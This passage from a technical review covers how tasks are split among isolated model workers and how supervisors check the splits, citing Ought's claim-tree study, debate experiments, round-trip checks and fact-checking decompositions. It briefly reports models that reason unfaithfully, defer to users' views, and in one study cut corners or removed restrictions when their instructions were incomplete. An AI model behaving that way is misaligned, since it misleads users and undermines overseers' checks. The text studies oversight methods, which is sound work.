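Splitting the question within one context barely lowered accuracy, while using separate contexts lowered it by a further 3.8 points. Splitting within one context produced most of the improvement on the test with inserted mistakes. On the other two tests, nearly all of the improvement required separate contexts, and splitting within one context made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

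The instructions may partly explain the result for inserted mistakes. When the model combined answers from separate contexts, the researchers told it that those answers were definitely correct and that it should defer to them. A model that follows this instruction will change its final answer when someone corrupts a subanswer. This deference makes the reasoning easier to audit, but it also makes a worker's real mistake more likely to reach the final answer.

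In a related test, a bad split looked like an improvement. The researchers asked questions after the user had described their own views, to see whether the model would just agree. A model that ignored those views would disagree about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought and 14.7% with separate contexts. But the researchers think the rate was higher because the model didn't phrase its subquestions in a way that let it infer the user's views. It may still have been inclined to agree with the user but lacked the information to do so.

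*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps interpret these results. Information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps in faithful reasoning, but can also reach it directly when reasoning is unfaithful. Isolation blocks the direct route for the workers, but that route remains open in recomposition, where the model sees the parent question and can ignore the subanswers.

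The advantage in faithfulness may be smaller now. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than other models, though that research used only one type of misleading hint.

Recent measurements of how delegation affects accuracy disagree. Stojanovska and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy mainly on facts newer than the model's training data. In *MS-Eval*, which has 166 office-type tasks, delegation improved results for most of the open models but worsened them for the closed ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. It also usually cost more. Anthropic's research system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal test. But Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use roughly four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as single agents, so some of this gain may come from doing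 more work. Anthropic also says that such systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context.

### Workers who ask and workers who guess

A worker who finds a subquestion unclear can also ask what it means. The supervisor can supply only the missing information, for instance that "them" means the control group, without revealing the parent question. Most research on clarifying questions is about agents that ask their users, but a worker with a vague subquestion is in much the same position.

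*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents with an unclear goal would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they received the information they requested. The estimated gain was 17.4 points larger when part of the goal was missing than when the goal was ambiguous. Perhaps agents notice missing information more easily than a second possible meaning.

It is hard to get workers to ask for missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' reactions to an incomplete request into asking a question, stating an assumption and continuing, or showing no sign of noticing. A supervisor can check a stated assumption. But the stand-alone test can't detect a gap the worker doesn't notice, because the reply looks like any other answer. If a worker answers "yes" to "Was it given to them?", the supervisor can't see whether the worker took "it" to mean the syrup or the medicine.

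Stojanovska and colleagues recorded an example in which GPT-5, the delegating model, had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel. It sent its worker a request for the year of the most notable film with that title. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker never reported that the request seemed to be about the wrong thing. It returned a guess of 1913, which the delegating model gave as its final answer.

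Workers can hide practical problems in the same way. When a website blocked access during a search, a single agent got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for an agent that had to delegate. The single agent sees the error message and can try another site, while a delegating agent learns of the problem only if the worker mentions it. In one case, the delegating agent kept sending workers to the same blocked site. Telling workers to report such failures helped only a little.

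*LHAW* (2026) reports that current agents cannot robustly recognise when information is missing, and that some cut corners or removed restrictions when their instructions were incomplete. Training can improve this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. If a decomposition contains ten vague subquestions and the worker asks for clarification on each independently with that probability, it has only about a 21% chance of asking about all ten.

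Rewarding every question would lead workers to ask about subquestions that are already clear. When *CLEAT* also counts fully specified instructions, the agent decides correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask.

A more capable worker isn't necessarily a better tester. For example, it may correctly guess from a paragraph on dosing that "them" means the control group, and so approve a subquestion that will confuse the cheaper model answering it later. To catch this, the supervisor can ask the tester to state what each pronoun refers to before answering, and compare that with what the writer meant. The supervisor can also plant some unanswerable subquestions and count how many the worker reports.

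## Subquestions that look answerable but have lost evidence

A worker who reads "Was it given to them?" might notice that something is missing. But a worker who gets only paragraph 12 and is asked whether the control group received a placebo has almost no chance of noticing the missing evidence, because neither the subquestion nor the paragraph hints at the failed delivery in paragraph 31. Even a worker who reliably reports unclear subquestions will answer this one, because its wording is clear.

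Ought met this failure in an experiment with real texts, which it described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought wanted to know whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones about a text they haven't read. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false.

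The expert argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a *claim tree*. The claim stood at the top, a few subclaims supported it, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

Judges assessed each step in isolation. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four judges assessed every step. Ought combined their estimates and counted a step as valid if the result was above a threshold. The claim passed only if every step was valid.

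The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim and did no better than chance. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps.

At depth 2, 10 of the 11 claims the method accepted were true (a precision of 0.91), but it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims (a recall of 0.42).

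Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. For each step, it took a percentile of the judges' estimates. At the 1st percentile, the most sceptical judge more or less decides. Other settings gave quite different results:

| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
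| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The settings in the last two rows would have seemed reasonable in advance, but with either one, four in ten accepted claims were false. The median accuracy was barely above the 51% that rejecting every claim would have achieved. The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. That range doesn't account for choosing the settings after seeing the results.

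The judges' scores partly separated false claims from true ones. At the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, rating most claims above 50% on average, including the false ones. It is also unclear whether the subclaims helped, because depth 1 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36 with its own best settings, and some judges at depth 2 could read more text than those at depth 1.

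The rule that one weak step is enough to reject a claim becomes harsher as trees grow. If judges independently pass each sound step 90% of the time, a sound tree with four steps passes 66% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. With three subclaims under every claim, such a tree has 121 steps, and judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4% of the time for the whole tree to pass half the time.

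### What went wrong in the trees

Ought went through the errors that occurred with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives (false claims that passed), although the precision and accuracy it reports for these settings imply eight. There were also 12 false negatives (true claims that failed). One tree could have several causes:

| Error | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
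| False positive | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| False positive | A step was too complex | 8 |
| False positive | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| False positive | The claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| False positive | The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 |
| False negative | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| False negative | It was unclear whether the claim was true | 5 |
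| False negative | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| False negative | The claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 |
| False negative | The subclaims were too specific | 3 |

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but the judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out this gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation from the review could show that the argument skipped a step.

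True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, without a sentence of praise. An expert who reads the paragraph knows the review is positive, but can't find a short quotation that would convince anyone else.

### Why a short rebuttal can fail

Ought found that many claims followed one pattern. Given a short quotation *q*, the claim *S* seemed more than 60% likely. Given the whole text *t* as well, it was less than 10% likely:

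P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

For example, the expert supported the false claim that a film is about a group of high-school activists by quoting the reviewer, who calls the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as various remarks in the review make clear, including one that a member of the group has finished college. But Ought found it hard to fit enough of these remarks into the 200 characters allowed for a rebuttal.

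A calculation with odds shows why. Suppose a judge starts out thinking the claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the odds are 1 to 1. The quotation is three times as likely to appear in the review if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. The rest of the text is thirty times as likely if the claim is false. A judge who reads the whole review therefore ends up with odds of 3 to 30, or about 9%.

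A rebuttal works very well when one sentence contains all the opposing evidence. The expert quotes that sentence, and the judge's estimate falls from 75% to 9%. In paragraph 31 of the drug-trial paper, for example, one sentence about the supplier is enough to show that the control group got no syrup.

Now suppose that the opposing evidence is spread evenly over ten independent sentences. Together they still count 30 to 1 against the claim, so each counts only about 1.4 to 1, the tenth root of 30. Quoting one sentence lowers the estimate from 75% to 68%. Quoting two, roughly what fits into 200 characters, lowers it to 60%, four lower it to 43%, and all ten are needed to reach 9%. An honest expert who is certain that the claim is false therefore can't convince the judge, whichever two sentences they quote.

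Ought suggested allowing rebuttals that make claims and support them with quotations. For example, the rebuttal "Remarks throughout the review show that the activists are adults" sums up all ten sentences, and a judge who believes this rebuttal should reject the original claim. But an isolated judge can't check the rebuttal, so other workers would have to, which adds steps and chances of error. Ought had not tested this idea.

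### Rebuttals from people who have read everything

Research on *debate* provides more evidence on rebuttals. In a debate, two people or models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge sees the whole argument, unlike the judges in Ought's experiment, but often sees only fragments of the text.

Short debates haven't helped judges much. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer, using up to three excerpts as support. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. The excerpts made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. The writers didn't respond to each other's arguments, so perhaps the judges needed replies. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans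 Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

Longer debates between skilled people worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly students from a university debate team. The judges never saw the story, and each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, but judges could ask questions and request more rounds. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The extra rounds may partly explain the difference, since a debater with several turns can quote all ten weak sentences. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than the single expert.

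Someone who has read the whole text can still overlook the important part. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. With a single human expert, 52% of the errors occurred because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

Recent experiments use stronger models but no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates on unfamiliar scientific topics raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, a clear gain, though random guessing would get 50%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop may be due to chance.

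*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped a weaker model to judge code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate with less computation.

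Judges in that experiment could check an objection because they could see the whole problem, but an isolated worker sees only a part. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the worker has to take a statement about the rest of the document on trust. Rebuttals also require somebody to read everything, which splitting the task was supposed to avoid.

### Asking again with more context

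A supervisor can also ask some subquestions twice, once with the original paragraph and once with more of the document. If the answer about the control group changes from yes to no when the worker gets the whole paper, paragraph 12 wasn't enough. This test doesn't need a gold answer or a quotation that sums up the missing evidence, so it can work even when the evidence is spread over ten sentences.

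Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, measured the effect of giving workers larger or smaller pieces of a text. They express a system's score as a fraction of the ideal score, and treat that fraction as the product of three others. The *task* fraction is the best that an ideal recomposition could do with perfect answers about each piece. The other two account for losses from the actual recomposition and from the workers' mistakes. If the task fraction is 0.6, the recomposition fraction is 0.9 and the worker fraction is 0.8, the system reaches 0.43 of the ideal score. Even perfect workers would raise this only to 0.54, because the evidence they need is not in their pieces.

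The researchers split texts of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. On five of six tasks, splitting matched or beat the best single model reading the whole text at once. It failed on scripts in which the workers had to identify a character whose name the researchers had hidden, because the clues were too scattered for any one piece to contain enough of them. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens generally made little difference. In the drug-trial paper, showing the worker paragraphs 11 and 13 along with paragraph 12 would be equally useless.

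Sometimes a worker can preserve the evidence by returning more of it. One task was to find the number at a given rank in a long list, such as the second-smallest. If one worker has 1, 9 and 12 and another has 2, 5 and 8, the answer is 2, but asking each for its second-smallest number produces 9 and 5. The system instead asked each worker for its two smallest numbers, which together always include the right one. This works because somebody can tell in advance what the recomposition will need, which isn't possible for the remarks in a script that will give a character away.

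Small samples can be enough to choose the size of the pieces. For a Llama model on one set of questions, testing each size on three documents resulted in pieces of 2,000 tokens and a score of 0.55. Testing on five documents resulted in pieces of 16,000 tokens and a score of 0.63, the best result in a full search. But this search used known answers, and without them a supervisor can only see whether the answers change.

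A changed answer doesn't always mean that evidence was missing. The same experiments showed that models make more mistakes as texts get longer, so the answer with more context may be the wrong one. A supervisor can control for this by also asking the subquestion with the paragraph and irrelevant text as long as the added context. If the answer changes only when the added text comes from the same paper, missing evidence is the likely cause. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the paragraph contained enough evidence, since the worker may overlook paragraph 31 even when given the whole paper.

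Asking every subquestion again with the whole paper in view takes a lot of reading. If a paper has 40 paragraphs and each of 40 workers reads one, they read 40 paragraphs in total. If each of them reads the whole paper, they read 1,600. Asking only five of the subquestions again adds 200 paragraphs. But a sample is better for estimating how often evidence goes missing than for finding each case. If 5% of subquestions have lost important evidence, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a single subquestion out of 200 has lost the evidence that decides the final answer, a sample of 20 will miss it nine times out of ten.

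### Looking for evidence that ought to be there

Asking whether a paragraph contains the kind of evidence a reliable answer requires may take less work. A paper about a finished trial should report what the control group actually received. The supervisor can ask the worker with paragraph 12, "Does this paragraph report what the control group received, or only what the organisers planned?" The worker will answer that it reports only a plan, and the supervisor will know to look further, even if nobody has noticed paragraph 31.

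Language models need this kind of prompt because they are bad at noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can identify text removed from a document. They did poorly, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. Software that splits a paper could easily insert such placeholders, but almost every paragraph would then have one on each side, and the worker still wouldn't know which gap matters.

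Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models detect errors in medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. The researchers made a flawed copy of each correct note by removing a fact, or by adding or altering something. Models then scored the notes with access to the consultation transcript. When something had been added or altered, the models preferred the correct note in 79 to 94% of pairs, depending on the test design. When a fact was missing, they preferred it in only 50 to 63%, where 50% is chance. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly.

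Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. With a separate check for each fact, the system flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the correct ones. Doing everything in a single prompt flagged 37% and 6%, at about a tenth of the cost per note, but still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

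The lists in this experiment came from the full transcript, but a supervisor who hasn't read the drug-trial paper has to write the list from general knowledge of how trials go wrong. That list would probably include failed deliveries and changes of plan, but it can't include a problem that nobody thought of. For the film banned in China, a useful item would have been "Which subclaim states what the reviewer was glad about?", because judges might then have noticed that none of them did.

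### Summaries of books

Evidence also gets lost when a system summarises a book piece by piece. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised every passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of those summaries until one remained. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries of these smaller texts. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

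A passage from the middle of a book may make little sense alone, so the researchers put as many summaries of earlier passages in front of it as would fit. This helped the model. Including the original text of earlier passages worked less well because the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

Summaries passed forward can't help with evidence that comes later. In the drug trial, the worker with paragraph 31 would learn about the planned syrup, but the worker with paragraph 12 still wouldn't learn that it never arrived. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, in which a detail may turn out to be important many chapters later.

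Earlier context didn't prevent every mistake either. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model summarised this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it is an invitation to dance. Human feedback was unlikely to correct such errors, because the researchers told people to compare each summary only with the text that the model had received.

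The best model's summaries of whole books scored 6 out of 7 slightly more than 5% of the time, and on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

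Wu and colleagues also describe a problem much like the ten weak sentences. An author may show growing love or resentment through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every worker reasonably leaves it out, and a major theme of the book disappears. The researchers suggested letting people and models consult the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but they did not try this, partly because their models could read so little at once.

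Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, later tested several ways of returning to the source. Whenever a model merged summaries, it also received passages from the original text, or received such passages instead of the summaries. They measured how well the facts in the result matched those in an expert's summary, and how well the result agreed with the original text. These are scores for 194 books with their larger model, Llama 3.1 70B:

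| What the model received when merging | Match with the expert's facts | Agreement with the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and selected sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Selected sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Passages that the model had cited, without summaries | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding original sentences to the summaries improved the match with the expert's facts by 3.4 points, but by only 1.5 points on court documents. Replacing the summaries with passages made the result much worse, because the passages contained a lot of minor dialogue and description and left out important events. Yet the method with the worst match agreed best with the original text, so a supervisor who checked only whether the book supports each sentence would have chosen the summary that missed the most.

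Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With the added sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% without them. These percentages would fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be as small as three claims.

The added text makes every merge longer, so it takes more compute. It also can't restore everything, because the system selects sentences from each part of the book at the start and can later choose only among those. If it leaves out a small sign of resentment in chapter 3, that detail is still missing when events in chapter 30 reveal why it mattered. To recover it, the merging model would have to query the book with a new question. Wu and colleagues had expected the original text to be most useful alongside a model that could answer such questions.

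## Subquestions that together ask something other than the parent question

The subquestions together may drop one of the parent question's conditions, add a new one or ask about something else, even when each subquestion is clear and comes with all the evidence needed to answer it. An isolated worker can't report this fault, because finding it requires knowing the parent question.

Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, trained a model to split questions without human-written examples of splits. One question, "How many copies of Roald Dahl's variation on a popular anecdote sold?", is about a single short story. The model split it into "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?" and "What is the name of the variation on a popular anecdote?" The answers were that Dahl's books have sold more than 250 million copies and that the story is "Mrs.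 Bixby and the Colonel's Coat". The system's final answer was "more than 250 million", although that figure covers all of Dahl's books. Rewriting the first subquestion as "How many copies have Roald Dahl's books sold?" would make it clear, but it would still be about all of his books instead of the one story.

A supervisor can look for such faults in at least three ways:

| Check | What it requires | What it returns | What it misses |
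|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the words | The parent question, the subquestions and their answers | Counts of new words, missing words and unused answers | Changes of meaning that reuse the same words |
| Recombine the subquestions | The parent question and the subquestions | A verdict on whether they match, sometimes with a corrected split | Misreadings that the writer and the checker share |
| Measure the effect | The gold answer, and runs with and without the split | Whether the split made the right answer more likely | Bad splits that help by luck |

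### Comparing the words

Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, needed many example splits to train a model that writes subquestions. They had another model generate these examples from a passage, an expected answer and words from the parent question. The generated subquestions sometimes included irrelevant details from the passage, so the researchers filtered them with three measures, ignoring common words such as "the":

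- θ is the number of new words, meaning words in the subquestions that appear in neither the parent question nor an earlier answer, divided by the number of words in the parent question.
- μ is the share of the parent question's words that appear in no subquestion.
- ν is the number of answers that no later subquestion uses and that don't contribute to the final answer.

A split passes if θ and μ are both below 0.3, their sum is below 0.4, and ν is zero.

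In their example, the parent question is "When was the 44th US President born?" and the first subquestion is "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" Suppose the second is "When was Barack Obama born?" The parent question has four words that count: "44th", "US", "President" and "born". The subquestions add one new word, "Hawaii", so θ is 1/4. "Barack" and "Obama" don't count as new because they come from the first answer. The subquestions also omit one of the four words, "US", so μ is 1/4 too. Each measure is below its limit, but they add up to 0.5, so the filter rejects the split.

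If the subquestion had asked for the 44th US President from Hawaii, μ would be zero and the split would pass despite the extra condition. This condition is harmless because Obama does come from Hawaii, but others may be false. *If We May De-Presuppose* warns that generated questions can introduce unverified assumptions that make fact-checking inconsistent.

The filter would catch the split about Roald Dahl, but only because it counts unused answers. The split adds one new word ("name") and omits one of the parent question's seven words ("sold"), so θ and μ are both about 0.14. But neither subquestion uses the other's answer, so one of the two answers goes unused.

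A bad split can also get a perfect score. Suppose the parent question about the invented drug trial is "Did the control group receive the placebo that the organisers had planned?" The correct answer is no, because the syrup never arrived. A model splits the question like this:

1. "What placebo had the organisers planned?" The answer is "a syrup without the drug".
2. "Had the organisers planned for the control group to receive a syrup without the drug?" The answer is "yes".

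All three measures are zero because every word in the subquestions comes from the parent question or the first answer, every word of the parent question appears in the subquestions, and the second subquestion uses the first answer. But the subquestions together cover what the organisers planned instead of what happened, and the resulting answer is wrong.

The filter can also reject a good split. It counts three words in "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Asking when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented adds "lived" and "invented" and drops "use", so θ is 0.67 and μ is 0.33, both over the limit. This would be a serious problem with political claims, which often imply more than they state, because subquestions about what a claim implies will often need words that the claim doesn't contain. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* presents splits of more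 than 1,000 such claims.

Khot and colleagues used the full filter only to prepare training data. When their finished system searched for the best way to split a question, it could use θ but not μ or ν, because a later subquestion might still supply a missing word or use an earlier answer. The system scored 80.5 out of 100 on its questions from DROP and 57.5 on HotpotQA when it ranked splits by θ alone. Adding a model trained to recognise splits that lead to correct answers raised these scores to 87.9 and 61.8.

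Even with that model, Khot and colleagues found three splits that left out a key part of the question when they examined 30 wrong answers on DROP. One contained the subquestion "When did Killgrew marry?" instead of "When did Killgrew marry Catherine?" θ counts only new words, so leaving out "Catherine" does not affect it.

### Recombining the subquestions

In a *round-trip check*, a language model recombines the subquestions and compares the result with the parent question. The model may distinguish planning a placebo from receiving one, even when the words are the same.

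*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) builds this check into a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Hi-Q first tries to answer a question whole, and splits it in two only if the passages it finds don't contain the answer. For example, to find out when a battle began in the birthplace of an album's performer, it may first have to identify the performer.

Before the two subquestions are answered, Hi-Q gives them to a model along with the original question. The model is instructed to judge whether the subquestions, when recombined, are equivalent to the original and keep all its conditions. If they aren't, the model writes a corrected pair. Hi-Q allows one such repair and stops splitting that question if the new pair also fails.

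To measure what the check contributes, Kim and colleagues removed it and ran the system on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions take two to four steps. The scores give partial credit:

| Steps in the question | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| All questions | 57.2 | 56.5 |

The check adds 0.7 points overall. The gain is larger for longer questions, which would make sense if early mistakes affect later splits, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Other parts of the system matter far more. Over three tests, splitting the question all at once instead of step by step lowered the score by 5.6 points, and ignoring which subquestion depends on which lowered it by 13.3.

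The gain is small partly because the check rarely has anything to repair. Hi-Q split 45% of the MuSiQue questions, and the check changed about 15% of those splits, so repairs affected roughly 7% of all questions. If the whole gain came from the repaired questions, their scores rose by about ten points on average, which is a large improvement.

Hi-Q also doesn't isolate its workers. The model that answers a subquestion and the model that writes the final answer both see the original question, so either can restore a condition that the split dropped. The check may be more valuable in factored reasoning than these results suggest, because an isolated worker can't restore a dropped condition.

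In this experiment, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the splits. This is cheap, but a model that misreads a question when splitting it may well misread it the same way when checking. Suppose a model drops a condition in 100 of 1,000 splits. A checker whose errors are independent catches 80% of these faults, leaving 20. If the checker instead shares the misreading behind half of the faults, it misses all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50, leaving 60 where a supervisor who assumed independent errors would expect 20.

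Using a different model as the checker should reduce this problem. The supervisor can also hide the parent question at first, because a model that sees it may inadvertently supply the missing part. One model sees only the subquestions and writes the question they would answer together, and a person or another model compares this with the parent. For the bad split about the syrup, the first model would probably write "Had the organisers planned to give the control group a placebo?", which makes it much easier to see that the split is about a plan. To measure how much a checker misses, the supervisor can delete a condition from some good splits and count how many of them the checker approves.

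Recombining can also miss a bad split, because subquestions can contain all the pieces of the parent question without their answers fitting together. Perez and colleagues trained their model partly by having it rebuild questions from its own subquestions. The split about Roald Dahl does well on that task, since joining "How many copies of Roald Dahl's" to "variation on a popular anecdote" nearly restores the original question. The split would fail only if the checker also tested whether one answer feeds into the other.

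The round trip also can't reveal problems that depend on the source text. For example, comparing the years in which the immigrants in Dua and colleagues' passage left each port looks like a reasonable way to split the question, but the passage gives the same year for both.

### Judging a split by its effect

Instead of asking whether a split means the same as the parent question, a supervisor can measure whether it helps. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, took this approach with questions about images. They found it hard to define precisely what makes a subquestion simpler than the main question and logically related to it, so they called a split good if

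P(right answer | image, question, split) > P(right answer | image, question)

where the split includes the answers to its subquestions. For "Can I eat this banana?", a good subquestion might ask about the banana's colour, because learning that it is yellow makes "yes" more likely. In their experiments, they used a simpler criterion and counted a split as good if the model gave the right answer after seeing it.

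Either version requires the gold answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a trial used a placebo, and a split raises this to 80%. The split was good if the trial did use a placebo and bad if it didn't. Without the gold answer, the supervisor sees the same two numbers in both cases.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes using the checking model's confidence in place of accuracy, because the two correlate strongly in fact-checking and confidence can be measured without gold answers. But confidence will also rise when a split replaces a hard question with an easy one, such as whether a paragraph mentions a placebo.

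A bad split can also lead to the right answer. Suppose the parent question is "Did this trial use a placebo?" and the subquestion is "Does the abstract mention a placebo?" If the trial had no placebo, the worker will probably answer no, and the system will correctly conclude that there was none. The split therefore meets the criterion, but the same subquestion fails on a paper that describes its placebo only in the methods section. A supervisor can discover this problem by testing the same wording on many papers, including some with misleading abstracts, but not from a single success.

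Khan and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 questions. Adding subquestions and answers written by people raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 89.8%. When the researchers scrambled the words of the subquestions and answers, accuracy still reached 86.0%, nearly two thirds of the improvement. The model did use the meaning, since the intact text worked better, but a supervisor judging decompositions only by their effect on accuracy would have approved many of the scrambled ones too.

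In another test, on whether a caption described an image, the model got 46.5% right, slightly worse than guessing. With subquestions from a much smaller model, it got 68.6% right, even though many of the subquestions looked like gibberish. The researchers used whichever threshold for accepting subquestions worked best on the same test, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Perez and colleagues found something similar with text. Their system scored 77.0 on HotpotQA without subquestions, 80.1 with its best ones, and 78.4 when the subquestions were simple questions picked at random from a large collection. The system had replaced names in the random questions with names from the original question, which probably helped it find relevant sentences.

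They also tested which inputs the recomposing model needed. It scored 80.1 with the subquestions and the sentences that answered them, 80.2 with only those sentences, and 76.9 with only the subquestions. So a subquestion can improve the final answer by leading to a useful sentence, even if it doesn't represent part of the parent question. That may be enough for a search engine. In factored reasoning, however, the supervisor wants to check the answer by following the subquestions, and can't do so if the split works for unrelated reasons.

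Measuring the effects of splitting is still useful for deciding whether to split at all. Khan and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model on a set of questions that require outside knowledge, and it initially answered 53% correctly. When the model wrote and answered its own subquestions, it corrected 14% of its wrong answers but spoiled 26% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, splitting would therefore correct about 66 answers and spoil about 140, lowering accuracy by about 7 points. When they split only the quarter of the questions on which the model was least confident, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, again with the cut-off that worked best in hindsight.

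### Splitting claims in fact-checking

Automated fact-checking systems often split a claim into *subclaims*, check each one against evidence and combine the verdicts. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare." A good split has one subclaim about the acquisitions and another stating that they were part of the expansion. A worse split has "Company X acquired two startups in 2020" and "Company X expanded into healthcare". Both could be true even if the startups made video games. A system that accepts a claim when the evidence supports all its subclaims would then accept a false claim.

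Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which a system judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it. In the split versions they found missing facts, missing relationships such as cause or contrast, vague wording, needless repetition and changed meanings. The faults depended on the splitting method's goal. A method that looks for the smallest possible facts tended to produce too many fragments, while one that keeps only verifiable statements tended to leave out context.

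Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured when splitting helps. They took 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news, split them into 1,169 subclaims, and had annotators label each subclaim and mark the sentences that supported the label. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out those that remained unverified. The scores, out of 100, give equal weight to true and false rumours:

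| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Subclaims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |

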